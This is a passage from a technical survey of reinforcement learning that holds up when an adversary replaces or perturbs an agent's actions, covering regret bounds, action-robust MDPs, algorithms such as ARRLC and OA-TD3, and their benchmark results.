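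Liu and Lai tested LCB-H in a grid world with 10⁹ episodes of ten steps, where d is 50 and the total possible reward is at most 10¹⁰. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret bound for CR-LSVI-UCB in this grid world is about 1.1 × 10⁹ without an attack, or 11% of that reward. Each changed action adds at most 5,500 to the bound. After about 1.6 million changes, or 0.016% of all steps, the bound exceeds the total possible reward, so it no longer guarantees anything. The bound for BrutePolicyElimination-RL exceeds 10¹⁰ even without an attack.

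If the actual corruption exceeds the ζ given to the algorithm, the only guarantee left is the trivial one that regret is at most proportional to T. Ye and colleagues suggest setting ζ to about √T by default when the limit on corruption is unknown.

The table leaves out factors of S, N, H and d from the regret.

| Algorithm | Limit known? | Attacker sees the action? | One changed action counts as at most | Regret | Computation |
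|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | No | No | 1 corrupted episode | C√T + C² | Efficient |
| BARBAR-RL | No | No | 1 in Cʳ, 2 in Cᵖ | √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) | Grows with the number of policies |
| BrutePolicyElimination-RL | No | Yes | 1 in Cʳ, 2 in Cᵖ | √T + (Cʳ + Cᵖ)² | Grows with the number of policies |
| COBE with robust UCBVI | No | No | H + 1 | √T + C | Efficient |
| CR-LSVI-UCB | Yes | Yes | 1 + 1/H | √T + ζ | Efficient if the weighted regression is |

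### The cost of guarding against arbitrary transitions

All five algorithms guard against transitions that no action could produce, such as one that takes the delivery robot straight to another city. An attacker who can invent such transitions could make a useless policy look better than the best one. An attacker who can only change actions is more restricted, and can do nothing in a state where every action has the same effect. This attacker also can't make any policy look better than the true optimum, except through noise, because every recorded reward comes from an action that the environment executed.

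SE-WR's margin includes the attack term twice, because the best arm may look too bad while another looks too good. If the attacker can only change actions, only noise can push an arm's average above the best arm's mean. A learner could therefore include the attack term just once and still keep the best arm safe. This halves the attack term's contribution to the margin, but the regret still grows at the same rate.

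None of the five algorithms uses the restriction. For environments with states, Liu's 2024 thesis offers a defence only against actions replaced with a fixed probability. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test that identifies environments naturally resistant to attacks on rewards, but they do not cover attacks on actions.

A simple construction, which does not come from these papers, suggests that there is little to gain in the worst case. The agent walks through branching corridors to one of L rooms, then takes one of N actions there. Only one combination of room and action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends. All others lead to a state with no reward. Whenever the agent chooses the right combination, the attacker replaces its action with a different one in the same room.

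The argument is the same as the lower bound for ordinary bandits, but with LN arms instead of K and a prize of almost H instead of 1, so the agent loses on the order of LNH·A. If each corridor splits into N branches, most of the states are rooms, so for long episodes the loss is of order SNH·A, whether or not the agent knows A.

The known-limit version of UCBVI has an attack term of SNC times a power of H. An algorithm designed specifically for changed actions could therefore improve the worst case only by powers of H, logarithmic factors and constants. It might do much better in particular environments, such as those where only a few states offer a harmful alternative action.

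*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) uses a similar attack on transition probabilities to prove a lower bound. The adversary interferes only when the agent picks the optimal action, and each interference uses 2 units of its total corruption limit C. With d actions, it can keep the agent from learning which action is best for about dC/2 visits to a state.

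### Training in a scrambled environment

The lower bounds above assume a limited attacker. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) studies what an agent can still learn if the attacker can falsify its entire training. The true transition probabilities X are drawn from a finite set. Before training starts, the attacker draws false transition probabilities Y from a distribution that depends on X, rather than changing actions one at a time. The agent trains only in the false environment and then has to act in the true one.

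The agent knows how likely each X is and how the attacker chooses Y, so the attacker must choose Y at random. If the attacker always made the same substitution, the agent could undo it. The attacker chooses the probabilities so that Y carries as little information about X as possible, subject to a limit on the average distortion the substitution causes. This is a rate-distortion problem, which is standard in information theory.

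The theorem of Lu and colleagues assumes that each possible environment has a different optimal policy, and that using any other policy there loses more than ε from at least one starting state. The agent's expected regret is then at least ε·p, where p is the probability that the best possible guess of X from Y is wrong. If there are M equally likely environments and Y carries I bits of information about X, then p satisfies

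h(p) + p·log₂ M ≥ log₂ M − I

where h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p). With eight environments and no information, this gives p of at least 0.71 (the true value is 7/8). If one bit gets through, the bound falls to about 0.35. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent has no other source of information about X.

In one example, an attacker sends drones to find out whether a defender has strong air defences. The defender tosses a coin to decide whether to show air defences throughout the probing, regardless of what it really has. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, they still are afterwards, so the attacker has learned nothing.

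Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get a similar effect by randomly relabelling the states the agent observes during training, and they mention attacks on actions as a possible extension. In the simplest case, the attacker tosses a coin before training and, if it lands heads, swaps two actions throughout. If the environment is equally likely to be the original or a version with the effects of those two actions exchanged, the agent's records contain no information about which action is better, and the policy it learns is wrong half of the time once the swapping stops.

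The harm comes from the difference between training and use. If the attacker keeps making the same swap after training, the agent's policy still leads to the right actions being executed, as in a permanently swapped bandit. If the swap ends and the agent keeps learning, its new records are correct and it can discover its mistake.

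## Planning for actions that are replaced with a fixed probability

With all the defences described so far, the agent loses more reward as the attacker changes more actions. If an attacker keeps changing a fixed share of the actions, the number of changes grows in proportion to T, and so do the regret bounds. The agent then can't expect to match the rewards it would get without an attack, but it can look for the policy that does best under the attack. This policy is often more cautious than the one that is optimal without an attack.

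Tessler and colleagues define this problem as the probabilistic action-robust MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one extra number, the probability ρ that the adversary's action replaces the agent's at any step (they write α). If the agent follows policy π and the adversary follows π′, the probability that the environment executes action a in state s is

(1 − ρ)·π(a|s) + ρ·π′(a|s)

The robust value of π is its expected total reward against the most damaging π′. The aim is to find the policy with the highest robust value.

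### The robust Bellman equation

For episodes of H steps, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, show that the highest robust values satisfy

V_h(s) = (1 − ρ)·max Q_h(s,a) + ρ·min Q_h(s,a)

Q_h(s,a) = R_h(s,a) + the expected value of V_{h+1}(s′)

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions available in s. With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary Bellman equation. A planner who knows the environment can solve it by starting at the last step and working backwards.

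The best policy never needs to randomise. This is unusual for a game between two opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the result depends on both moves at once, so a predictable player loses. Here the environment executes only one of the two actions, so the expected value is a term that depends only on the agent's choice plus a term that depends only on the adversary's. Each side can optimise its own term with a single action. An adversary who sees the agent's choice first gains nothing, because its own action counts only when the agent's does not. (In Tessler and colleagues' other model, which blends the two actions, randomising can help.)

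Suppose an agent chooses between two routes and then acts once more. Route 1 leads to a state where the best action gives 10 and the worst gives −20. Route 2 leads to a state where they give 8 and 7. The robust values of these states are

- Route 1: 10·(1 − ρ) − 20·ρ = 10 − 30ρ
- Route 2: 8·(1 − ρ) + 7·ρ = 8 − ρ

Route 1 is better only when ρ is below 2/29, or about 0.069. With ρ = 0.1, route 1's state is worth 7 and the other route's state is worth 7.9. The adversary may also replace the agent's choice of route, but this does not affect which route the agent should choose.

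In a problem with one state and one step, Q is the mean reward, which does not depend on ρ, so the robust choice is the ordinary best action. Robust planning matters only when a choice affects which states the agent visits later, and therefore how much harm a replaced action could do there.

A bandit agent that still has to learn the means is also fairly safe from this kind of attacker. In the earlier example with means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the attacker could execute arm 3 when the agent chooses arm 1, and arm 1 when it chooses arm 2. If these changes happen only in a random share ρ of the rounds, the average rewards recorded for arms 1 and 2 tend towards 0.9 − 0.7ρ and 0.5 + 0.4ρ. Arm 1 still looks better than arm 2 unless ρ is above about 0.36. An attacker who could choose which rounds to change needed only 345 changes in a million rounds.

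### Policy iteration

When the environment is known, Tessler and colleagues find the robust policy by probabilistic robust policy iteration, which repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it. The adversary is now just part of the environment, so any standard method for MDPs will do.
2. In every state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest sum of reward and discounted next value, using the values from step 1.

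In the two-route example with ρ = 0.1, the adversary starts by always taking the best action, so the agent chooses route 1 and expects a total of 10. The adversary then switches to the worst action in both final states. At the start, it switches to route 2, which leads to a state worth 8, while route 1 leads to one worth 10. The agent's best response is now route 2, with an expected total of 7.9. Finally, the adversary switches to route 1 at the start, because that route now leads to a state worth only 7. The expected total falls to 0.9 × 7.9 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.81, and neither side can improve on it.

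Policy iteration for general two-player games has to solve a small game in every state during the second step. Here it only has to find a minimum, because the adversary's best action doesn't depend on the agent's action in that state.

In the soft version, the adversary moves only part of the way to its new policy. It keeps its old policy with weight 1 − η and adopts the new one with weight η. Tessler and colleagues prove that each iteration multiplies the largest error in any state's value by at most

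1 − η + γη

where γ is the discount factor. With η = 1 this is γ, the rate of the basic version. If γ is 0.99, the basic version is guaranteed to reduce the error a hundredfold in about 460 iterations, and the soft version with η = 0.1 in about 4,600. Tessler and colleagues expect the soft version to cope better with errors in the estimated values, but they leave the analysis to future work. They also use it as the basis for their deep-learning experiments.

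The model is a special case of the robust MDP, in which a planner prepares for the worst transition probabilities and rewards within a given set. Specifying a suitable set is often difficult, but here the single number ρ determines it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore can't represent every kind of worst-case disturbance.

### Robust temporal-difference learning

Policy iteration needs the transition probabilities and rewards. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, present a method that learns from experience instead. Temporal-difference learning adjusts an estimate after every step, using the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state. In Q-learning, the best-known version, Q(s,a) moves a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Klima and colleagues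 change this target to

r + γ·[ (1 − ρ)·max Q(s′,a) + ρ·min Q(s′,a) ]

The agent can learn from this rule without experiencing an attack, because it uses its own Q-values to work out what an attacker would do in the next state and includes that possibility in the target. The general form of the method allows several alternative controllers, each with its own probability, so it can also represent random failures. A variant based on Expected SARSA replaces the maximum with the average over the actions the agent takes, including its random exploration.

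Klima and colleagues prove that both methods converge to robust Q-values for a fixed ρ, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. The proof gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how much experience the agent needs.

The methods were tested on cliff walking, a standard problem on a 4-by-12 grid. The start and the goal are at the two ends of the bottom row, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Ordinary Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs right along the edge of the cliff.

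Even a small risk of replacement makes this route a bad choice. A replaced action at the edge reduces the return by about 107, including the lost progress, and the route passes ten cells where this can happen. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two moves. By a rough calculation, the detour is worthwhile once ρ is above about 0.002.

Klima and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then tested it in 50,000 trials with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2 per step. On cliff walking, the robust methods did about as well as the better of the ordinary ones, probably because the grid has few safe routes. The differences were clearer in a second grid, where two agents jointly steer a robot around puddles. Robust Q-learning did best there at every attack probability. Even at 0.001, it found a route that was as short as the ordinary one but further from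 the puddles.

### ARRLC

Liu and colleagues add a guarantee on how fast the agent learns. Their algorithm, ARRLC (Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates), keeps two estimates of every Q-value, one optimistic and one pessimistic. As in UCB, the difference between them shrinks with more data. The agent's policy takes the action with the highest optimistic value. That action may be good or merely untested. A simulated adversary takes the action with the lowest pessimistic value.

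At each training step, the algorithm itself replaces the agent's action with the adversary's with probability ρ, and it attributes the result to the action it executed. This gives it data on the most harmful actions and the states they lead to, which it needs to estimate how much damage an attack could do.

After each episode, ARRLC works backwards from the last step. For every state, step and action it has tried, it computes

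- optimistic Q = average reward + average optimistic value of the next state + margin
- pessimistic Q = average reward + average pessimistic value of the next state − margin

and keeps both within the range of possible totals. The margin is narrower when the next state's value varies little. The optimistic value of a state is then (1 − ρ) times the optimistic Q of the agent's action plus ρ times the optimistic Q of the adversary's action. The pessimistic value uses the same two actions with their pessimistic Qs.

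With high probability, these estimates satisfy

optimistic value ≥ best robust value ≥ robust value of the current policy ≥ pessimistic value

in every state. The simulated adversary may not be the worst possible one, because it relies on estimates. The last inequality holds anyway, since the lowest pessimistic Q can't exceed the pessimistic Q of the truly worst action, which in turn can't exceed its true value.

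The certificate is the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values at the starting state. If the optimistic value is 7.9 and the pessimistic value is 7.5, the current policy is within 0.4 of the best robust policy. ARRLC returns the policy with the smallest certificate, so the user also learns how good the policy is guaranteed to be.

With S states, N actions and T episodes, as before, and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is of order

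√(SNH³T) + S²NH³

up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues write the main term as √(SAH³K), where A is the number of actions and K the number of episodes. This regret adds up how far each episode's policy falls short of the best robust value. It doesn't count the reward lost during training, when the algorithm takes bad actions on purpose.

The main term of the upper bound matches the known lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, the case ρ = 0. The upper bound does not grow with ρ, so in this worst-case sense the robust problem needs no more data than the ordinary one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) stress this in the published version of the paper. Algorithms for general two-player games can also solve the problem, but Liu and colleagues calculate that the two best candidates need N or H² times as many episodes.

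At realistic scales, the lower-order term, S²NH³, matters more than the leading one. Cliff walking has 48 cells and four moves, and Liu and colleagues used H = 100. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, S²NH³ is about 9.2 billion. The bound falls below the largest possible regret, HT, only after about 93 million episodes. Training took about 5 seconds per 100 episodes on one processor core, so that many episodes would take about 54 days.

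Liu and colleagues also analyse a simpler algorithm, AR-UCBH, which updates its Q-values directly instead of estimating transition probabilities. Its regret is of order √(SNH⁵T) + SNH². The main term is H times larger than the model-based algorithm's, but the other term is much smaller, so the bound becomes useful at about 190 million episodes, only twice as many.

In practice ARRLC learns much faster than the bound suggests. Liu and colleagues trained it with ρ = 0.2 on cliff walking and on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where training took 22 seconds per 100 episodes. They then tested it by replacing each action with probability p, using either a random action or a fixed one (a step down in the grid or a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart), and averaged the results over 100 runs. Overall, ARRLC collected much more reward than ORLC, a similar algorithm that does not plan for attacks,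 and converged faster than robust temporal-difference learning.

The fixed attack is weaker than the one ARRLC plans for. At the start of the cliff grid, for example, the most harmful move is right, off the cliff, while moving down does nothing. The tests therefore show that the policy copes with frequent disturbances, but they don't measure how well it performs against the worst adversary the model allows.

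### If ρ is wrong or the training data are false

Both learning methods need ρ as an input, but a rough estimate may be enough. In the two-route example, the policy changes only at ρ = 0.069, so an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of that value. Klima and colleagues trained their methods with ρ = 0.1 and tested them at other attack probabilities. The robust methods still did better than the ordinary ones in most cases.

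Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, prove a similar result for a person who follows an algorithm's advice with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps to old habits. The best advice stays the same over ranges of this probability. They also show that a plan that assumes full compliance can be arbitrarily bad even when departures are rare. If the worst outcome on route 1 were −2,000 instead of −20, a 1% chance of replacement would reduce the route's value from 10 to about −10.

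The methods also assume that no one else is changing actions during training. Suppose an attacker is replacing 5% of the actions with the worst one, and the agent cannot see this. The agent records an average of 8.5 for the best action on route 1 and 7.95 for the best action on route 2. These averages already include the effect of the attack, so an ordinary learner would correctly choose route 1. A robust learner with ρ = 0.05 would allow for the attack a second time, arrive at about 7.1 and 7.9, and choose route 2. The robust methods are therefore most useful when the agent trains in a simulator or a protected setting and meets the attacker later.

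### An attacker who chooses its moments

Random replacement is a reasonable model of a faulty motor or a gust of wind, but an attacker who chooses when to interfere can do much more damage by changing the same number of actions.

Suppose the two-route problem has 18 additional steps at which no action matters. With ρ = 0.05, the environment replaces one action per 20-step episode on average, and the robust policy takes route 1, where the expected return is 8.5. An attacker who changes one action per episode can always change the one in the final state of that route, so the agent gets −20 every time instead of the 7 it would have got on route 2. The planner therefore chooses the wrong route even though it used the correct average rate. If the attacker only changes actions in the final state, route 1 becomes the worse choice once the attacker changes about 0.35% of all actions.

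Sometimes no policy helps against an attacker. In cliff walking with H = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the environment replaces 20 actions on average if the episode lasts all 100 steps. When the replacements are random, I roughly estimate that a cautious agent falls less than once per episode. An attacker with 20 changes could use them all at the start, sending the agent off the cliff 20 times in a row and reducing its total reward by 2,000.

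The planner could set ρ to the attacker's highest probability of striking in any one state instead of the average rate. Tessler and colleagues note that ρ may differ between states, so the planner could use the higher value only where it is needed. But an attacker who always strikes in some state has a probability of 1 there. If any state could be the target, the planner would have to set ρ = 1 everywhere. The agent would then have no influence on what happens, so all policies would look equally good.

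When attacks come in long runs, a cautious policy can also do worse than the ordinary optimal policy. Suppose the adversary controls every action in 10% of episodes and none in the rest. The agent's policy then matters only in the episodes without an attack, so the ordinary optimal policy is best. In the example, route 2 was better when actions were replaced independently at the same rate. Here route 1 is better, with an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2 for route 2.

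Some existing attacks choose when to act. Wu and colleagues describe look-ahead attacks on continuous actions that concentrate on critical steps. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attacker that can make a fixed number of changes per episode to the actions of a team of agents. It first changes one agent's action, then those of the teammates that would adjust most to help that agent. To decide when to begin, it predicts the next 20 steps and favours the moment when the attack would reduce the team's expected reward the most. Lee and colleagues report that earlier robust training methods for teams were highly vulnerable to this attack, and that teams trained against it were considerably more robust. The paper's model tracks how many changes the attacker has left, which a single replacement probability can't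 represent.

Other recent work limits the attacker differently. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lets the attacker slightly shift a continuous action at every step. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) let an adversary control the transitions at Λ fixed steps of every episode, while the other steps follow fixed probabilities. The adversary can therefore interfere at those steps in every episode, which random replacement rules out.

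This protection becomes expensive as Λ grows. The regret bound still grows only as √T, but it is of order

H·S^Λ·√(T·S·N^(Λ+1))

With ten states and five actions, each additional vulnerable step multiplies the bound by about 22, or by about 7 if the vulnerable steps are consecutive. If the agent doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

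## Training continuous controllers against bounded changes to their actions

At every step, a walking robot's controller outputs one number per motor, usually a torque scaled to lie between −1 and 1. An attacker between the controller and the motors can shift each number by up to ε, the perturbation size, at every step. With ε = 0.2, a torque of 0.5 can become anything from 0.3 to 0.7. These shifts are harder to notice than a complete replacement of the action. A single shift of this size does little harm, but the attacker chooses the direction each time and can keep pushing the robot towards a fall.

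States and actions in this section are continuous, so the defences rely on neural networks. The proofs for these defences apply only to idealised versions of the algorithms, and most of the evidence is test scores from simulated robots.

### Mixing the agent's action with the adversary's

In the noisy action-robust MDP, a mixture model from Tessler and colleagues, the environment executes (1 − w)·a + w·b, where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. How far the adversary can shift the action depends on a. If actions range from −1 to 1 and w = 0.1, the adversary can lower an action of 1 by up to 0.2 but cannot raise it, and it can move an action of 0 by up to 0.1 in either direction.

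When actions are replaced at random, the best policy never needs to randomise, but here it may have to. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. The agent wants to be as far from zero as possible and does not care on which side. If it always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is (1 − 2w)², or 0.64 for w = 0.1. If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, a push that moves one of these towards zero moves the other away from it. The expected reward is

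½·(1 − w + wb)² + ½·(−(1 − w) + wb)² = (1 − w)² + w²b²

The adversary's best choice is b = 0, which leaves the agent with 0.81.

Tossing a coin helps only if the adversary has to choose b before the coin lands. An interceptor who sees the chosen action can push against it every time, which brings the reward back to 0.64. Against such an attacker, the agent gains nothing by randomising and can choose the action with the best worst case. A coin toss might therefore help against an unexpectedly heavy load, but not against malware on the link to the motors.

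The mixture is also harder to solve, because the adversary's update in policy iteration is no longer a simple minimum in each state. The convergence proof for the soft version of policy iteration does not apply to it, and Tessler and colleagues describe their training method as a heuristic for this model.

### Training an agent alongside an adversary

Tessler and colleagues extend DDPG, which trains two neural networks. The critic estimates the Q-value of an action in a state, and the actor outputs an action for each state. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Their method adds a third network, the adversary, and trains it to lower the same estimate. During training, the environment executes the mixture of the actor's and adversary's outputs plus exploration noise, and the critic learns the value of the mixture. A second version randomly replaces the actor's output with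 the adversary's instead of mixing them.

The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah. Tessler and colleagues chose the settings, including w = 0.1, on Hopper and kept them for the other tasks. They tested the trained agents by replacing some actions with random noise, and by making the robots heavier or lighter than in training. In most tasks both versions did better than ordinary DDPG, even when nothing disturbed the robot.

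Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a form of regularisation, a restriction during training that helps a model generalise. To find the source of the gain, they also trained agents on data collected without the adversary's interference, while still updating the networks as if it were present. The mixture version kept most of its gain, so the changed training objective seems to matter more for that version than collecting data under interference. The random-replacement version needed both the changed objective and the interference.

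However, slight changes in the settings could radically change the mixture version's performance. Performance also fell when the adversary received more updates than the agent. On the InvertedPendulum task, which requires balancing a pole, the random-replacement version did worse than ordinary DDPG, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task at all.

According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), adversarial training in general can become unstable because the adversary can learn faster than the agent and create disturbances that are too aggressive. Letting the adversary change only the agent's actions limits its influence, but according to the same paper, this suits uncertainty about actions better than lasting disturbances to the robot's dynamics. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adapts the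 perturbations during training to reduce the loss in average performance that comes with robustness. It reports stable performance and greater robustness than existing methods on MuJoCo tasks.

The 2019 tests provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, because random noise pushes the robot in different directions and partly cancels out, and a change in mass does not depend on what the robot is doing.

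### Attacks that plan ahead

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) presents two attacks that do respond. The attacker knows the agent's neural network and has a copy of its training environment. One, the myopic attack, may shift the action by b at each step. It moves the agent's action down the gradient of the estimated reward, then scales the resulting shift back to the permitted size.

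The look-ahead attack has a total allowance B for a window of H steps and can spend it unevenly. At each step, the attacker

1. simulates the rest of the window and computes a harmful shift for every step in it,
2. divides the remaining allowance among these shifts,
3. applies only the shift for the current step, subtracts its size from the allowance and plans again.

The simulation uses the agent's unshifted actions, so a plan doesn't account for how its shifts will change the robot's path. Replanning at every step partly corrects this.

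The attacker must also choose how to measure the size of a change across the components of an action. Limiting the sum of the absolute shifts (the ℓ₁ norm) tends to concentrate the attack on a few motors, while limiting the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ₂ norm) spreads it over more of them. The attacker faces the same choice when dividing the allowance over time.

Lee and colleagues gave the attacks the same total allowance by setting b = B/H. In the Lunar Lander task, where the agent controls a spacecraft's engines, only the look-ahead attack reduced a PPO agent's reward when B was 3 and H was 5. At B = 5 the myopic attack also visibly reduced the reward, but the look-ahead attack reduced it severely. These allowances are large, since the engine controls range from −1 to 1 and B = 5 over five steps permits an average shift of 1 per step. Look-ahead attacks were also generally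 stronger on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, although their advantage shrank once the allowance was large enough for the myopic attack to succeed too.

Spreading the attack over time usually worked better than a few strong pushes. In Lunar Lander, concentrated attacks tended to switch off the vertical engine, but the agent could fire it again before crashing. Under a continuous attack it had no chance to recover. In one episode the spacecraft landed, then took off again and hovered until time ran out, wasting fuel. The attacker had directed most of the attack at the up-down control, which suggests that such attacks could also help engineers find which motors most need protection.

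Neither attack finds the worst possible sequence of shifts. The attacker has no direct access to the true reward and relies on the agent's Q-values or, for PPO, on the probability that the policy gives each action. A low-probability action is not necessarily harmful.

### A critic for the worst shift

Training a separate adversary network costs extra experience and can fail in the ways described above. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues do without one. Their method, optimal adversary-aware policy iteration (OA-PI), trains a critic to estimate directly how well a policy does against its most damaging attacker. For a policy π that does not randomise, the update is

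Q_adv(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γ · the expected value of [ min Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ) ]

where the minimum is over all shifts δ with no component larger than ε. Each update searches for only one shift, but Q_adv at the next state already includes the damage from later shifts, so repeated updates account for an attacker who plans the whole episode.

Nie and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction. Suppose two estimates of Q_adv differ by at most 10 for every state and action. Their minima then differ by at most 10, and with γ = 0.99 the updated estimates differ by at most 9.9. Repeated updates therefore bring any starting estimate to the same limit, the policy's true value under the optimal attack.

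The policy then switches to the actions with the highest worst-case value. Nie and colleagues prove that this never lowers the policy's value under attack, and that repeating the two steps leads to the best policy. The last line of the convergence proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is not valid in general, as the squared-reward example shows. The result holds for policies that do not randomise, because they do not need the swap. For randomised policies, the attacker is defined as choosing a shift before the agent draws its action, so the theory does not cover an attacker who sees the action first.

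The practical version for robots, OA-TD3, builds on TD3, an improved form of DDPG. It keeps the ordinary critics and adds Q_adv. The actor maximises

ω·Q(s, a) + (1 − ω)·Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

where δ* is the worst shift found and ω is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent is therefore a compromise between performance with and without an attack, and the theorem about the best policy does not describe it.

The algorithm searches for δ* with projected gradient descent. It computes how the critic's estimate changes with each component of the shift, moves every component by ε/K in the direction that lowers the estimate, and clips any component that has gone past ±ε back to that limit. It repeats this K times, where K is 15 to 20. The search can stop at a local minimum and miss a worse shift. The value it finds is then always higher than the critic's true minimum, so the agent may seem safer than it is.

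The two kinds of critic sometimes pull the actor in opposite directions. Suppose the ordinary critic's gradient is (1, 0) and that of Q_adv is (−1, 1). With equal weights their average is (0, 0.5), which brings no improvement by the ordinary critic's measure. When two gradients conflict like this, OA-TD3 removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²)·g₂

and likewise for g₂. The gradients become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both estimates. Without this projection, OA-TD3's score on Hopper under one of the attacks below fell from 2,554 to 1,025, slightly less than ordinary TD3 achieved.

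The search for δ* accounts for most of the extra computation. On Walker2d, OA-TD3 took 5.4 hours to complete the same number of training steps that TD3 completed in 1.9 hours. But OA-TD3 learned more per step and matched TD3's unattacked score after 2.7 hours.

### Scores under attack

Nie and colleagues tested each policy with random shifts and with two attacks that choose shifts by gradient descent. The ordinary-critic attack minimises the usual Q-value, which assumes no further attacks. The worst-shift attack minimises Q_adv, which accounts for the attack's later shifts. The researchers trained new critics for each policy they attacked. The table gives the average total reward per episode. "Noise" means TD3 trained with random shifts, and "2019 methods" gives the higher score of Tessler and colleagues' two versions.

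| Task | Method | No attack | Ordinary-critic attack | Worst-shift attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5,548 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Ant | Noise | 5,330 | 3,283 | 2,130 |
| Ant | 2019 methods | 705 | 184 | 56 |
| Ant | OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 4,928 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,953 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Walker2d | Noise | 3,830 | 3,189 | 1,064 |
| Walker2d | 2019 methods | 2,616 | 2,389 | 1,070 |
| Walker2d | OA-TD3 | 4,725 | 4,006 | 1,172 |
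| Hopper | TD3 | 3,155 | 1,110 | 621 |
| Hopper | Noise | 2,887 | 1,149 | 778 |
| Hopper | 2019 methods | 2,865 | 2,381 | 806 |
| Hopper | OA-TD3 | 3,618 | 2,554 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,745 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| HalfCheetah | Noise | 11,167 | 6,379 | 2,902 |
| HalfCheetah | 2019 methods | 1,461 | 1,323 | 676 |
| HalfCheetah | OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 7,786 | 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest score in every column, including the one without an attack. Its advantage is large against the ordinary-critic attack, where it scores about twice as high as TD3 on Walker2d and Hopper. Against the worst-shift attack, only its result on Ant is impressive. On Walker2d it loses three quarters of its reward, and its lead over TD3 (1,172 ± 317 against 740 ± 281) is modest given the margins of error. On HalfCheetah it keeps 27% of its unattacked score, while TD3, which has no defence, keeps 30%.

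Training with random noise takes less computation than OA-TD3 and gives between half and three quarters of its improvement over TD3 under the worst-shift attack on Ant, Walker2d and Hopper.

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the 2019 methods score lower without any attack than TD3 does under the strongest one. Part of this gap may come from their older base algorithm, DDPG, but Nie and colleagues' comparison includes no plain DDPG agent to test this. The result may therefore not contradict Tessler and colleagues' finding that adversarial training improves ordinary performance, since they compared their agents with DDPG. Nie and colleagues also used the settings recommended in the original paper, which Tessler and colleagues had chosen on Hopper, and the 2019 methods perform much better on that task.

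The results differ for a version of OA-PI based on PPO. Under the worst-shift attack on Hopper, its score falls from 3,413 to 2,575, while ordinary PPO's falls from 3,180 to 1,473. On Ant, the same attack reduces its score from 3,135 to 523, and ordinary PPO scores −114. How well OA-PI protects an agent therefore depends heavily on the robot and the base algorithm.

Nie and colleagues tuned ε for each task, using 0.15 for Ant, 0.3 for Lunar Lander and 0.2 for the other tasks, so the scores do not show which robot is hardest to protect. On Walker2d, they also tested the same agent, trained with ε = 0.2, against attackers with different limits. Under the worst-shift attack, OA-TD3 scored 4,099 at a limit of 0.1, 1,172 at 0.2, 827 at 0.3 and 351 at 0.4. The agent had already lost most of its protection at the limit it was trained for, so training with ε = 0.2 may not be enough for an operator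 who expects shifts of 0.2.

### Shifts that are linked over time

If only the size of the shift in an action is limited, an attacker can push a robot fully to the left at one step and fully to the right at the next, which wind or a dragging load would not do. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds a second limit on how much the shift may change between consecutive steps, usually a fifth of the size limit ε. If a single motor's shift can be at most 0.2 in either direction, the attacker then needs at least ten steps to go from one extreme to the other.

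Their defence, GRAD, builds up a collection of agents and a collection of adversaries. In each round it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing adversaries, then a new adversary against a mixture of the agents. It sets the proportions of each mixture so that neither side could do better with a different mixture of its current members. An agent trained this way has to cope with many adversaries, whereas ordinary adversarial training prepares an agent mainly for the latest one. The convergence proof assumes a fixed number of discrete actions, so it does not apply to the robots in the experiments. GRAD may also need several rounds, each with new networks to train, which is a problem when computing power is limited.

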